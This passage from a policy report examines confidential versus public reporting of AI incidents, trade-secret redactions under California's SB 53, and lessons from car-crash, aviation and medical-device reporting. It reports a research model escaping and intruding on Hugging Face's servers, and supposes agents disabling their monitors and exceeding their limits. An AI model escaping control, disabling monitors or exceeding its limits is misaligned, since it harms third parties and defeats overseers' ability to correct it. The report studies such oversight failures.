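One reading of these events is that publicity did what the confidential channel failed to do. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the most serious known incident of its kind, but a public announcement led within four months to a detailed technical report, disclosures by three other developers, proposals to change the law, and a lawsuit. The attorney general may also have had other reasons to act, but his investigation seems very unlikely to have started without the announcement.

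The other reading is that the law's threshold, not secrecy, prevented the report. If so, the case is weak evidence of how well confidential reporting works once a report arrives. A lawmaker who accepted this reading would rewrite the definition and keep the confidentiality rules as they are.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first outsider to notice the intrusion. It saw intruders on its own servers and needed no disclosure law to do so. No journalist, researcher or watchdog found the intrusion by reading OpenAI's documents, and the research model behind most of it had no transparency report because OpenAI never released the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode told KQED that this was the first very big example of a capable model escaping in a way that "actually harmed a third party", and the harm made the intrusion visible from outside.

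Hugging Face's announcement on July 16 probably also mattered because, after that date, a company with the right skills was looking for the attacker and had evidence that pointed toward OpenAI. OpenAI might well have come forward anyway, and it did so the day after making the link. But the gap between 80 incidents and 27 suggests that it was less forthcoming about incidents that no victim had made public.

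The second reading better explains why Cal OES received no report, but it is less persuasive as a defense of SB 53's confidential channel. Even with a perfect definition, the report would have been due two weeks after the announcement, at an agency that cannot order a developer to change anything. A report would have been useful in late May or June, when people at OpenAI knew enough to be worried, but a deadline that starts when a company recognizes a disaster would not have required one then. A duty to report rule-breaking by agents every month, whether or not it hurt anyone, might have produced one.

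Victims can't always be relied on to detect and disclose a problem. Hugging Face had security staff who could spot an intruder and a reason to speak up, but the customers and suppliers of a drifting firm like Larkfield may suffer no harm they can trace to the drift. An intrusion that the victim never noticed would also be missing from the public record, so the known cases make detection by victims look more reliable than it is.

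A combination of the two kinds of oversight that McCubbins and Schwartz described got furthest in California. An outside alarm brought in an official with the power to demand answers, and those answers included a number that neither channel had produced on its own. But the California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered the subpoenas mostly with public information and blog posts. The rest was redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders, with general descriptions of selected incidents.

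## How trade-secret claims limit the public and the regulator

According to California, OpenAI sent redacted messages even in response to a subpoena. A company can cite security, customers' privacy, or other reasons for withholding information, but trade secrecy applies to the widest range of documents. It limits both what a developer has to publish and what an agency may do with a file it already holds.

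### What counts as a trade secret

According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), information is a trade secret only if it is valuable because it is secret, its owner guards it, and it is neither common knowledge nor easy for competitors to find out for themselves.

The value requirement matters most for drift. A trade secret's value has to come from keeping the information from people who could profit by using it, so a fact that would only embarrass the company is unlikely to qualify.

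| Information | What a rival could do with it | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model without paying to train it | Plainly a trade secret, unless the developer has released them |
| Training methods | Skip months of experiments | Plainly a trade secret in detail; a general description probably is not |
| Evaluation results | Little after release, since rivals can test the model themselves; more before release | Doubtful for released models, stronger for unreleased ones |
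| Incident logs | Copy code or find security holes, but gain little from the bare fact that an agent broke a rule | Some passages qualify |
| Share of work done by AI | Little with a single figure; a breakdown by task could show where automation pays | Doubtful, depending on the detail |

Companies can interpret the definition of a trade secret very broadly. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025), by a legal researcher at Yale, argues that virtually any information can qualify, including knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a developer has achieved a particular capability could be a trade secret.

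Tennick Labs, the invented developer, could use that reasoning to protect the figure that shows its drift, the 5% of agents' code changes that its engineers now read. If its models keep improving anyway, a rival that learned the figure might decide to save money by cutting back on review too. The claim is therefore not absurd, but a court might doubt that the figure was worth much to anyone except Tennick's critics. Anthropic publishes its own estimate of how much research Claude leads, which also suggests that a single figure of this kind has limited value as a secret.

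Courts usually decide whether information is a trade secret only when somebody sues, and until then the company's view prevails. Disclosing information to settle its status could destroy the secret, so most owners simply assert secrecy, even for information that may not qualify, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

### Redactions under SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) allows a developer to redact the documents it must publish under the law if the redactions are necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the character of the redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

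Suppose Tennick, a large developer, promises in its framework that engineers will read at least 60% of all changes to its training systems. Tennick blacks out the sentence and adds a note: "Details of internal development process, withheld as a trade secret." That note probably satisfies the duty to describe the redaction. SB 53 still requires Tennick to keep the promise, because a large developer must comply with its own framework, but outsiders can't tell when Tennick breaks it. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaching its framework, which it could not have done if OpenAI had redacted the relevant passage.

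The act does not require developers to send the unredacted text to the state, and it does not authorize Cal OES to request it. The 2025 drafts of similar bills in New York, Michigan and Illinois did let the attorney general request it, according to Hattingh. California's attorney general could try to subpoena the text during an investigation. He could also argue that a redaction was not "necessary" and that the published framework therefore broke the law, but he would first need a reason to suspect that the redaction was unnecessary.

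Companies have a strong incentive to redact too much. Suppose publishing the 60% promise would cost Tennick $2 million in lost contracts, and there is a 2% chance that the attorney general successfully sues over the redaction. With a maximum penalty of $1 million, the expected fine is at most $20,000, a hundredth of the cost of publishing.

Contracts with other companies add to that incentive. Developers often license data and tools under non-disclosure agreements, as Martinez (2025) points out in a law review article. SB 53 allows a developer to redact its own trade secrets but does not mention its suppliers' secrets. The developer may be able to argue that another law requires it to protect those secrets, but it is unclear how much redaction that would justify. It therefore risks a lawsuit from a supplier if it redacts too little and a fine from the state if it redacts too much.

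Martinez adds that the right to redact applies only to published documents, not to what goes to the state. But the developer writes the confidential summary of internal-use risk that Cal OES receives, so it can leave a fact out instead of redacting it. A redaction in a published framework at least shows readers that something is missing. Cal OES gets no such sign when a summary omits something, so in this one respect the public is better placed than the regulator.

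### Public records requests

The Freedom of Information Act's fourth exemption, the main one available to a federal AI agency, covers both trade secrets and confidential "commercial or financial information" that an agency obtained from someone else. It therefore protects much information that would not qualify as a trade secret.

The Supreme Court widened the exemption in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual stores took in through the food stamp program. For decades most courts had asked whether releasing such information would probably cause substantial harm to the owner's competitive position. The Court dropped that test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under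 an assurance of privacy.

Before 2019, a federal agency that wanted to withhold Tennick's review figures from the public would have had to explain how a rival could use them. Now it would mainly have to show that Tennick kept them private and expected the agency to do the same. Nearly every internal sign of drift would pass that test.

Even when the exemption applies, a 2016 amendment to the act lets an agency withhold a document only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York decided that these interests are the commercial or financial interests of the company that supplied the information. A reporter could argue that a drop in human review embarrasses Tennick without harming those interests, but Tennick would reply that the embarrassment would drive away customers.

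Officials also have personal reasons to withhold information. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who releases a company's confidential information without legal authority can be imprisoned for up to a year and must be fired. An employee who withholds too much faces no comparable penalty. If an agency decides to release a document, the company can sue to stop it, in what is known as a reverse-FOIA suit. If the agency withholds it, the person who requested it can sue too, but has to argue about pages that only the other side has read.

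Neither federal act applies to Cal OES, and California has exempted its AI reports from the state's own public records law.

### Paying for a published secret

A legislature can order companies to publish trade secrets that they won't disclose voluntarily. Such an order can conflict with the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property of this kind.

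Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides. The Supreme Court held that publishing the data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when federal law promised confidentiality, could be a taking. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after Congress changed the law in 1978, because it then knew that the agency might publish the data. The Court did not block publication even of the protected data, because Monsanto could seek compensation instead.

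The outcome depended on whether the company had a reasonable expectation of secrecy when it invested in the information. Lower courts have sometimes found that expectation without any promise, as Hattingh explains. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a law that would have let a state publish the ingredients of tobacco products when that could reduce health risks. Nobody had promised Philip Morris secrecy, but American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret.

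Hattingh worries that generous redaction rules will create the same tradition for AI. If developers can spend ten years redacting anything they regard as a trade secret, they will have a better argument that the state owes them compensation if it then changes the rule. A legislature can reduce the risk by acting early and applying a new duty only to future information. For example, it would be easier to make Tennick publish next year's review figures than last year's.

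#### xAI's lawsuit

California's training-data law, AB 2013, is the first big test of these arguments for AI. Since January 1, 2026, developers of generative AI available to Californians have had to post a high-level summary of their training data covering 12 topics, such as its sources, size and whether it includes personal information. Unlike SB 53, the law has no exception for trade secrets.

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued California's attorney general over the state's training data law on December 29, 2025. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI published a limited summary the next day.

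On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal declined to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI had not identified its secrets precisely enough. Its complaint conceded that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and did not allege that xAI's datasets were unusual or that xAI cleaned them in a distinctive way. The judge accepted that dataset details could "hypothetically" be trade secrets (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026), so a company that described its secrets more exactly might do better.

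Courts judge most takings claims like xAI's by weighing three factors, which Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, applies to the case:

- **Economic damage.** A company that has found a better way to filter data can report that it filters data without revealing how. Hattingh doubts that a summary as general as those of OpenAI and Anthropic would reveal a trade secret.
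- **Public purpose.** Researchers could use the summaries to look for bias, or for test questions that a model had already seen in training. Hattingh concedes that disclosure to a regulator might meet part of this need.
- **Expectations.** California already makes companies disclose the chemicals in cleaning products and cookware, and no tradition protects summaries of AI training data. The state is on weaker ground where the law reaches back to models released since 2022, because their developers can no longer avoid it by staying out of California.

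Hattingh expects SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act to be safer from such lawsuits because they aim to prevent mass deaths and because they exempt trade secrets. But the trade-secret exemption also lets developers hide information that would expose them.

### Compelled speech

xAI also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. Such cases often depend on how strictly the court examines the law. Under strict scrutiny, the state must have a compelling interest and fit the law tightly to it, and few laws survive. Under the intermediate test for commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.

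Judge Bernal found that AB 2013 makes companies speak directly to the public instead of reporting to the government. Under a 2025 precedent from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, such laws generally face strict scrutiny unless they regulate commercial speech, according to PPC Land. The judge thought AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech because the summaries help people choose between AI products. He applied intermediate scrutiny and decided that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point, which was not enough to suspend the law.

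This reasoning gives confidential reporting a legal advantage, since a duty to report to an agency does not force a company to address the public. It also doesn't fit drift well. A hospital that buys Tennick's model might well want to know whether anyone has read the code behind it. But if Tennick keeps a model for its own research, customers have no product to compare with others, and the state would need a different justification for making Tennick publish its review figures.

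The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that courts should relax their review of laws that promote accurate information about commercial products (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The court had not published a decision by November 28. Judge Bernal has paused his proceedings until the appeal is decided, but developers must still publish their summaries. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so a ruling will leave the constitutional questions open.

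Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that in November the same court let California require companies to disclose greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the state's requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. If judges treated AI disclosure the same way, a requirement to report how many code changes nobody read might survive more easily than a requirement to forecast catastrophe, because the count is a fact about the company's own operations. The comparison may not hold, though, because the laws serve different purposes.

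### Crash reports for self-driving cars

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required carmakers to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. The agency receives each report in full and publishes most of it. A company can claim confidentiality for only three fields: the narrative of the crash, the software version, and whether the car was within the area or conditions the system was designed for.

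*Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla claims all three for virtually every driver-assistance crash. Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 such reports, about 85% of the industry's total, and withheld the narrative in 99.9% of them, so the public can read about four. All other carmakers have filed around 700 reports, so the public can read at most about 15% of all the narratives. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs.

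Tesla's large share of the reports doesn't show that its cars are more dangerous, since its customers probably drive more miles with driver assistance than anyone else's. But the monthly count of crashes keeps rising, and the fields missing from the public data would help to explain it. Outsiders could use the software version to check whether crashes increased after an update, and the operating-area field to see how often drivers used the system where Tesla did not intend them to. NHTSA can study both questions, but the public has to trust it to do so.

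Journalists have partly worked around the redactions. Lambert's team matches the published fields, which include the city, month, time, road type and speed before the crash, with police accounts and local news of fatal accidents. This can link a report to a known crash but can't show what the software was doing. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes that involved Teslas standing still in traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, for reasons Tesla redacted.

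#### What 17 robotaxi reports had hidden

Tesla also redacted the crash narratives for its robotaxis, which began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. Its rivals Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility published theirs. Tesla argued that competitors could use the details to judge its progress and that publication would cause it "financial harm". Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (February 2026) could report the number of crashes, but the narratives were still secret.

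In May 2026, Tesla withdrew its claims and opened all 17 narratives it had filed by then. The summaries in Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* sort into four groups:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the robotaxi | 8 |
| The robotaxi hit a stationary object while its software was driving | 6 |
| The robotaxi hit a stationary object while a remote operator was driving | 2 |
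| A dog ran into the robotaxi | 1 |

The first group helps Tesla, because six of those eight robotaxis were standing still. Secrecy had made the company look worse than it was, which Electrek called a "self-inflicted wound".

The two crashes under remote operators matter more to anyone interested in human control. In July 2025, a car would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for help. A remote operator took over and drove the car up a curb into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In January 2026, another operator took over in a similar situation and hit a construction barricade at 9 miles per hour. People usually think of a human takeover as a safeguard, and nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA could have learned from a total of 14 that takeovers had caused two crashes.

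Tesla's reversal suggests that the narratives were never worth much to rivals, though they may instead have lost their value within months as the software changed. Either way, claims to commercial secrecy in a fast-moving field should expire after a set time.

Even though NHTSA can read the full reports, it may learn about a crash months late. By late September 2025, the agency had opened an audit because many of Tesla's reports described crashes that had happened several months or more earlier, according to its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025).

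Redaction is still an issue. NHTSA recently sent Tesla 21 questions about its new robotaxi, the Cybercab, and the public version of the answers contained no information, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026).

### Waymo's permit file

Waymo, the robotaxi company that shares an owner with Google, publishes its crash narratives but has fought to protect other safety documents. It needed a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to deploy its cars in the state, and its application explained how it would operate safely. A person who has never been publicly identified requested the file. The DMV let Waymo mark the passages it wanted withheld and released the rest.

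When the requester objected to the redactions, the DMV told Waymo that the agency would have to release the full text unless a court stopped it. Waymo sued the DMV in January 2022. The disputed passages covered how the company would respond to emergencies, what it would do if a car drove where it was not supposed to, and how its cars handled San Francisco's tunnels and steep hills. Waymo argued that releasing them would help its competitors and discourage companies from investing in the technology in California. About a month later, a judge in Sacramento granted an injunction that kept the passages secret.

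The DMV always had the whole file and could use it to decide on the permit. But the agency had little reason to fight for publication, and the requester had to oppose Waymo without reading the disputed text. Even if every redaction was justified, the public could not judge whether the DMV had asked Waymo good questions about emergencies.

California's trade-secret privilege does not apply if it would tend to conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. A reporter could use that exception against a company that publicly promises human review and then secretly abandons it, but would first need some evidence that the company had done so.

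### When the regulator has the facts

Trade secrecy rarely stops a government from obtaining information. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that drug companies have to admit inspectors, tax authorities can demand financial records, and antitrust officials can subpoena commercial details. In those fields, however, legislators have decided what companies must do, so officials know what to ask for. Governments have not yet settled how to regulate advanced AI, and a regulator cannot demand Tennick's review figures until somebody thinks to ask for them. Companies might also manipulate what they share, as financial firms tend to do with stress tests.

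The bigger restriction applies after Cal OES receives the information. It must "strongly consider" trade secrets before it passes a report on and must keep them out of its annual report. SB 53 does not define a trade secret, so Cal OES, whose staff specialize in emergencies rather than commercial law, has to judge these claims itself, presumably by California's general definition.

Suppose Cal OES reviews five incidents in a year, and four of them involve agents that disabled their monitors during long training runs. That pattern is the most useful thing the agency could tell the public. One developer objects that the length of its training runs is a trade secret and that rivals could guess whose runs they were, since only a handful of companies are covered. A cautious official will probably report only that there were five incidents, and no outsider can challenge that decision because the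 reports are exempt from records requests.

An agency that cannot keep a company's files can also miss changes over time. Suppose an AI regulator's staff read sensitive documents on site, as bank examiners may. An official who visited Tennick in January might learn that engineers read 80% of code changes. A different official who visited in October would see 5% and have no earlier figure to compare it with, and Tennick could honestly say that 5% was normal for that autumn. The agency can easily avoid this by leaving the documents at the company and recording the percentage, which is of little use to a thief.

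The European Union's AI Act has a stricter version of this problem. Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code, to request only strictly necessary data, and to delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. An official who suspects that a developer's practices are slowly changing will find it hard to prove in advance which data is strictly necessary. If the AI Office considers its work on a model report finished once it has assessed the model, it may have deleted a 2026 report by the time a change shows up in 2028. It could avoid this by stating from the start that it needs the reports to compare a developer's practices over several years.

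EU institutions can refuse access to a document if disclosing it would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The US exemption for confidential business information has no such balancing test.

### How much secrecy to protect

Developers' strongest argument for secrecy is that disclosure helps their rivals. xAI says that California's law gives competitors a "roadmap" to how it trains its models, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, and it told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. A company will have less reason to spend heavily on finding a better method if others can copy it immediately.

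This argument is convincing for methods and weights, but much weaker for general facts and for most measures of oversight. Bommasani and colleagues add that companies already produce much of the relevant information for internal use, and believe the industry could be more open without giving up anything important. In a similar debate over computer security, software companies warned that openness would destroy their incentive to innovate. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) observes that growing transparency does not seem to have crippled the software industry, but it does not assume that AI will turn out the same way.

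Theft of confidential reports is a more serious concern than companies' critics sometimes admit, because a single break-in at a regulator could expose every developer's information. This is a reason for the state to collect less technical detail, but not to give up figures on human review.

Candor is the hardest of the three to settle. Waymo, Zoox and others kept filing detailed crash narratives even though anyone could read them, so publication doesn't necessarily stop companies from reporting when the law requires it. But a crash leaves a damaged car, a police record and often a witness, so a company that hides one is likely to be caught. At Tennick, nobody outside the company knows that review has fallen, and managers might stop measuring it if the figure were about to become public. A lawmaker who wants to publish such a figure therefore also has to require companies to measure it.

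The main argument for disclosure is safety. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, says that removing certain data from training is probably the best safeguard against helping people build biological or chemical weapons. Its *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) says that without transparency nobody can tell whether a developer has removed that data. However, a regulator could check this in confidence, and a public list of what a developer did not remove might help people trying to build such weapons.

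Hattingh proposes two changes to disclosure laws. Developers could not redact information as a trade secret if the public needs it to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risk, but they could still withhold it on security grounds. They would also have to submit their redactions to the attorney general, who could contest them after giving the company a hearing. American law on hazardous chemicals already works similarly and lets members of the public petition for a challenge.

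The burden on companies and officials would probably be small, because only a handful of developers publish these frameworks and each may redact only a few dozen passages a year. A more important weakness is that the exception depends on catastrophic risk. Tennick would argue that its review figures concern ordinary engineering, and the attorney general would have to show how unread code could lead to a catastrophe.

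Lawmakers could avoid that argument by naming specific facts that no company may treat as a trade secret. California has done this with certain health and safety data, and Pennsylvania's rules on storage tanks can require a company to disclose safety information even if it is a trade secret. A list for AI developers might contain the share of code changes that a person has read and the number of times agents exceeded their limits each quarter. Rivals would learn little from either number, especially if publication were delayed by three months.

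When information really is too valuable to publish, a law can give selected outsiders access to it under non-disclosure agreements. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) recommends this for expert audits.

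## Confidential reports with published results

An expert audit under a non-disclosure agreement can let the public benefit from information that most people cannot read. A government agency can also strip the names from confidential reports and publish the rest, publish reports after a delay, or rely on private verifiers who have access to companies' files. American aviation and medicine have both combined secrecy with publication for decades, with very different results.

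### How pilots report their own mistakes

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia flew into a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

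The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 to fill this gap. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the United States, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), the FAA had recognized that people would not trust a program run by the agency that could punish them.

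Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics report anything they thought unsafe to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), whether or not it caused harm. The system received about 400 reports a month at first. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* counts 106,087 reports in 2023, or about 408 per working day, and by April 2026 the system had received more than 2.3 million.

Two analysts from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics screen each report within five working days. They combine reports of the same event and sometimes telephone the reporter. NASA then returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing and destroys the original report. According to an older NASA summary, the system had collected more than 1.4 million reports without ever exposing a reporter's identity.

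Reporters get a limited immunity in return. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the day the pilot learned or should have learned of it.

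Because accidents do not qualify, the immunity rewards people for reporting near misses, which AI companies have no widely adopted system for collecting.

NASA publishes selected reports, without names, in a searchable database and quotes others in a monthly newsletter. When a report describes a hazard that someone could fix, NASA also sends an alert to the organization in charge. NASA's figures for 2014 to 2023 add up to 1,556 alerts from about 928,000 reports, or one alert per roughly 600 reports.

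Some of these alerts led to repairs. In 2023, after an alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. The FAA agreed to correct its charts after another alert that two of them gave different directions for the same holding pattern. NASA credits the reports with contributing to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans unnecessary conversation during the riskiest parts of a flight.

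NASA admits that nobody can count the accidents the system has prevented, and most of the evidence comes from the agency that runs it. But the examples are specific, and the six weeks before the TWA crash show how such a system could save lives.

The FAA warns against using the data to measure trends. Nobody investigates a report unless it leads to an alert, and many incidents go unreported. Even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. The annual total also depends on how much people fly, so its 39% fall in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, is not evidence that pilots became more careful.

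That is a serious weakness for detecting drift, because drift is a trend. The system also conceals which airline a report came from, so a reader might learn that some crews skip their checklists, but not that one airline has started to tolerate this.

An AI version could still pick up early signs of problems. Suppose engineers at Tennick Labs, the invented developer, could tell a neutral agency in confidence that they had approved 40 code changes in a morning without reading any. Ten such reports could reveal the habit before it caused harm. But the FAA can encourage pilots to confess by waiving the suspension of their certificates. Engineers need no license to write code, so the state has no comparable punishment to waive. Tennick's engineers would mainly fear losing their jobs, and the whistleblower protection in SB 53 covers only some of them.

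### The device reports that doctors could not see

Makers of medical devices must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about injuries and malfunctions. Most of these reports go into a public database called MAUDE, which doctors and researchers search for signs of safety problems. Starting in 1997, the FDA also granted some manufacturers exemptions that let them file alternative summary reports, spreadsheets that covered many events at once and never appeared in MAUDE. The agency granted 108 of these exemptions, according to Jeff Shuren, then head of its device center (Shuren, in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*).

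The FDA had a sensible reason to create the program, since about 15 reviewers were receiving thousands of reports every month, many of them nearly identical. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official who helped design the program, called reading them one by one "mind-numbing". With a spreadsheet, a reviewer could quickly look for new problems or spikes in old ones.

In March 2019, KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* revealed how many reports were missing from MAUDE, the FDA's public database of medical device injuries and malfunctions. In 2016, MAUDE received 84 reports about surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue during an operation, while the FDA received nearly 10,000 through a hidden program. Doctors who searched MAUDE could therefore see less than 1% of that year's stapler reports.

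One of those doctors was Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon who had seen a stapler lock up while he was helping remove an appendix. He searched the database and found nothing. When he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds said that a stapler had malfunctioned on them or a colleague. Robert Califf, who was the FDA's deputy commissioner and then its commissioner between 2015 and 2017, told KFF Health News that he had never heard of the program.

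A public database that looks complete can mislead people more than no database at all. Christine Posin, a consultant to device companies, described how sales representatives could print the public reports about a rival's product and present their own as safer. A company with an exemption would look better than an honest competitor without one. Ethicon, one of the two major stapler makers, said it had not used the exemption, while Medtronic, which owns the other, had.

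The FDA had all of this information. In 2004, S. Lori Brown, then an FDA official, published a medical journal article on stapler accidents. She had found more than 5,100 reports in the first 28 months of hidden filings and called the number of deaths in the public data a "reason for concern". The agency did not put staplers in a stricter category until 2021.

Reviewers may not have read the spreadsheets closely either. The program was not supposed to accept death reports, except some involving certain older heart valves. In *Five things found in the FDA's hidden device database*, Lupkin (2019) counted 176 deaths, 59 of them ineligible. Only eight of those 59 appeared to have been revised in later filings. The FDA replied that it normally contacted the manufacturer when it noticed such a report, and that ineligible deaths were 0.001% of all reports.

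The agency responded to the investigation fairly quickly, and in June 2019 it ended the program, revoked the 13 remaining exemptions and posted two decades of data. Lupkin counted 5.7 million incidents in the files, while MedTech Dive reported that the FDA's own total was more than six million. According to ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*, summary reporting had concealed more than 350,000 apparent breast implant injuries.

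The FDA also warned doctors about staplers. Shuren reported that the agency had received more than 41,000 reports about them between January 2011 and March 2018, including 366 deaths. In October 2021 it moved staplers for internal use from Class I, the least regulated category, to Class II (FDA's *Surgical Staplers and Staples*). The stapler count ends almost a year before the news investigation, so the agency may already have been looking into the problem. Even so, journalists got the hidden files opened, which an official's published concern had not done in 15 years.

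### Publishing reports late or in part

The FDA tried a compromise before it ended the program. From 2017, manufacturers had to add a "companion" report to MAUDE giving the total number of events in each quarter's spreadsheet. The public could then see that events had been reported, and anyone could request the details under the Freedom of Information Act, but a reply could take up to two years.

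The summary program that replaced the old one works in a similar way, but it covers only malfunctions, not deaths or serious injuries. Lupkin found that 87% of device types were eligible for it. Patient advocates fear that these reports will be as hard to count as the old ones, because a single entry can stand for 156 events.

Something similar had already happened with pelvic mesh, an implant that supports organs. Under a separate exemption for complaints from lawsuits, one maker filed a single "injury" report with a spreadsheet of 1,175 injuries attached, so a researcher counting entries would have counted one instead of 1,175. The FDA could prevent this cheaply by recording the number of events in a searchable field and basing every total on it.

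Changes in reporting rules can also look like changes in safety. Medtronic reported 1,000 malfunctions or injuries involving surgical staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after the exemption had ended, but nothing suggests that the staples became 11 times worse. If California widened its definition of a reportable AI incident, the number of reported incidents would also jump, and newspapers might well mistake the increase for a decline in safety.

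Late publication is better than none, but a long delay greatly reduces its value. The device files came out up to 20 years after manufacturers had filed them. According to KFF Health News, people soon put them to use, for example in a lawsuit over a stapler. The files could help a patient sue, but they came too late to help a surgeon who chose a stapler in 2005. Lenz (2019), in *FDA Updates MDR Program in an Effort to Increase Transparency*, notes that the agency released the data only as compressed files, one for each year, which shut out most casual readers.

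Engineers at Tennick Labs read 80% of agents' code changes in January, 50% in April, 25% in July and 5% in October. Suppose the company had to publish that figure every quarter, three months late. In July, the public would see the fall from 80% to 50%, when the true figure was already 25%, but they could still ask questions before it reached 5%. With a delay of one year, they would not see the first fall until the following April, when engineers had been reading almost none of the changes for six months.

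For individual incident reports, a law could make the delay depend on the reason for secrecy. A report about a security hole could stay confidential until the developer closes the hole, but for no more than six months, so that the developer could not postpone publication by leaving it open. The published version should state how many passages or reports are missing, because surgeons who searched MAUDE had almost no sign that anything was missing.

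### Letting selected outsiders in

Some information is too sensitive to publish even after a delay. Christopher Morten, a law professor, argues in *Publicizing Corporate Secrets* (2023) that American agencies have more legal room than they usually admit to share the corporate secrets they hold. He argues that they can do so safely by choosing who receives the information and limiting what recipients may do with it. For example, a researcher might promise not to pass files on or use them commercially, and face penalties for breaking that promise.

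Under such a scheme, Kwazneski could have applied to study the hidden stapler reports. He had the expertise, a good reason to look and no product to sell. He would also have been looking for something the FDA's 15 reviewers were not, because he had watched a stapler fail during an operation. Researchers with access to several years of Tennick's internal-use summaries might similarly ask why the latest one no longer included a phrase about human review.

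But outsiders cannot ask for files they don't know exist, and Kwazneski did not know about the hidden database. An agency that offers this kind of access therefore has to publish a catalog of its holdings. A catalog from Cal OES could list each developer's summaries with their dates and lengths, and readers would notice if a summary were late or suddenly much shorter.

Outsiders can also find useful information inside a company without going through an agency. In 2026, outside reviewers with weeks of access to OpenAI's internal monitoring systems found gaps in them, which OpenAI then worked to close. OpenAI had agreed to the review. A developer with more to hide could decline, unless the law gave outsiders a right of access.

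Confidentiality limits what these reviewers can do with their findings. If a researcher discovers that Tennick's engineers have stopped reading code but has promised to keep its files secret, the researcher can warn only the company and perhaps the agency. Others can publish only what the company allows, as METR did after assessing Anthropic's research. A better agreement would let reviewers publish their conclusions in their own words and let the company object only to specific technical details, with someone independent to settle disputes.

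Whoever chooses the outside reviewers has a lot of influence over the results. A company will tend to pick reviewers it expects to be friendly, and an agency may avoid those who have criticized it. Reviewers who hope to be invited again have a reason to soften their criticism. Public admission criteria and a rule requiring the agency to explain each refusal would reduce the problem but not remove it.

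### California's independent verifiers

On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on private organizations that check AI companies. Senator McNerney's office said the first, SB 813, carries out a main recommendation of the expert panel that reported to the governor in 2025.

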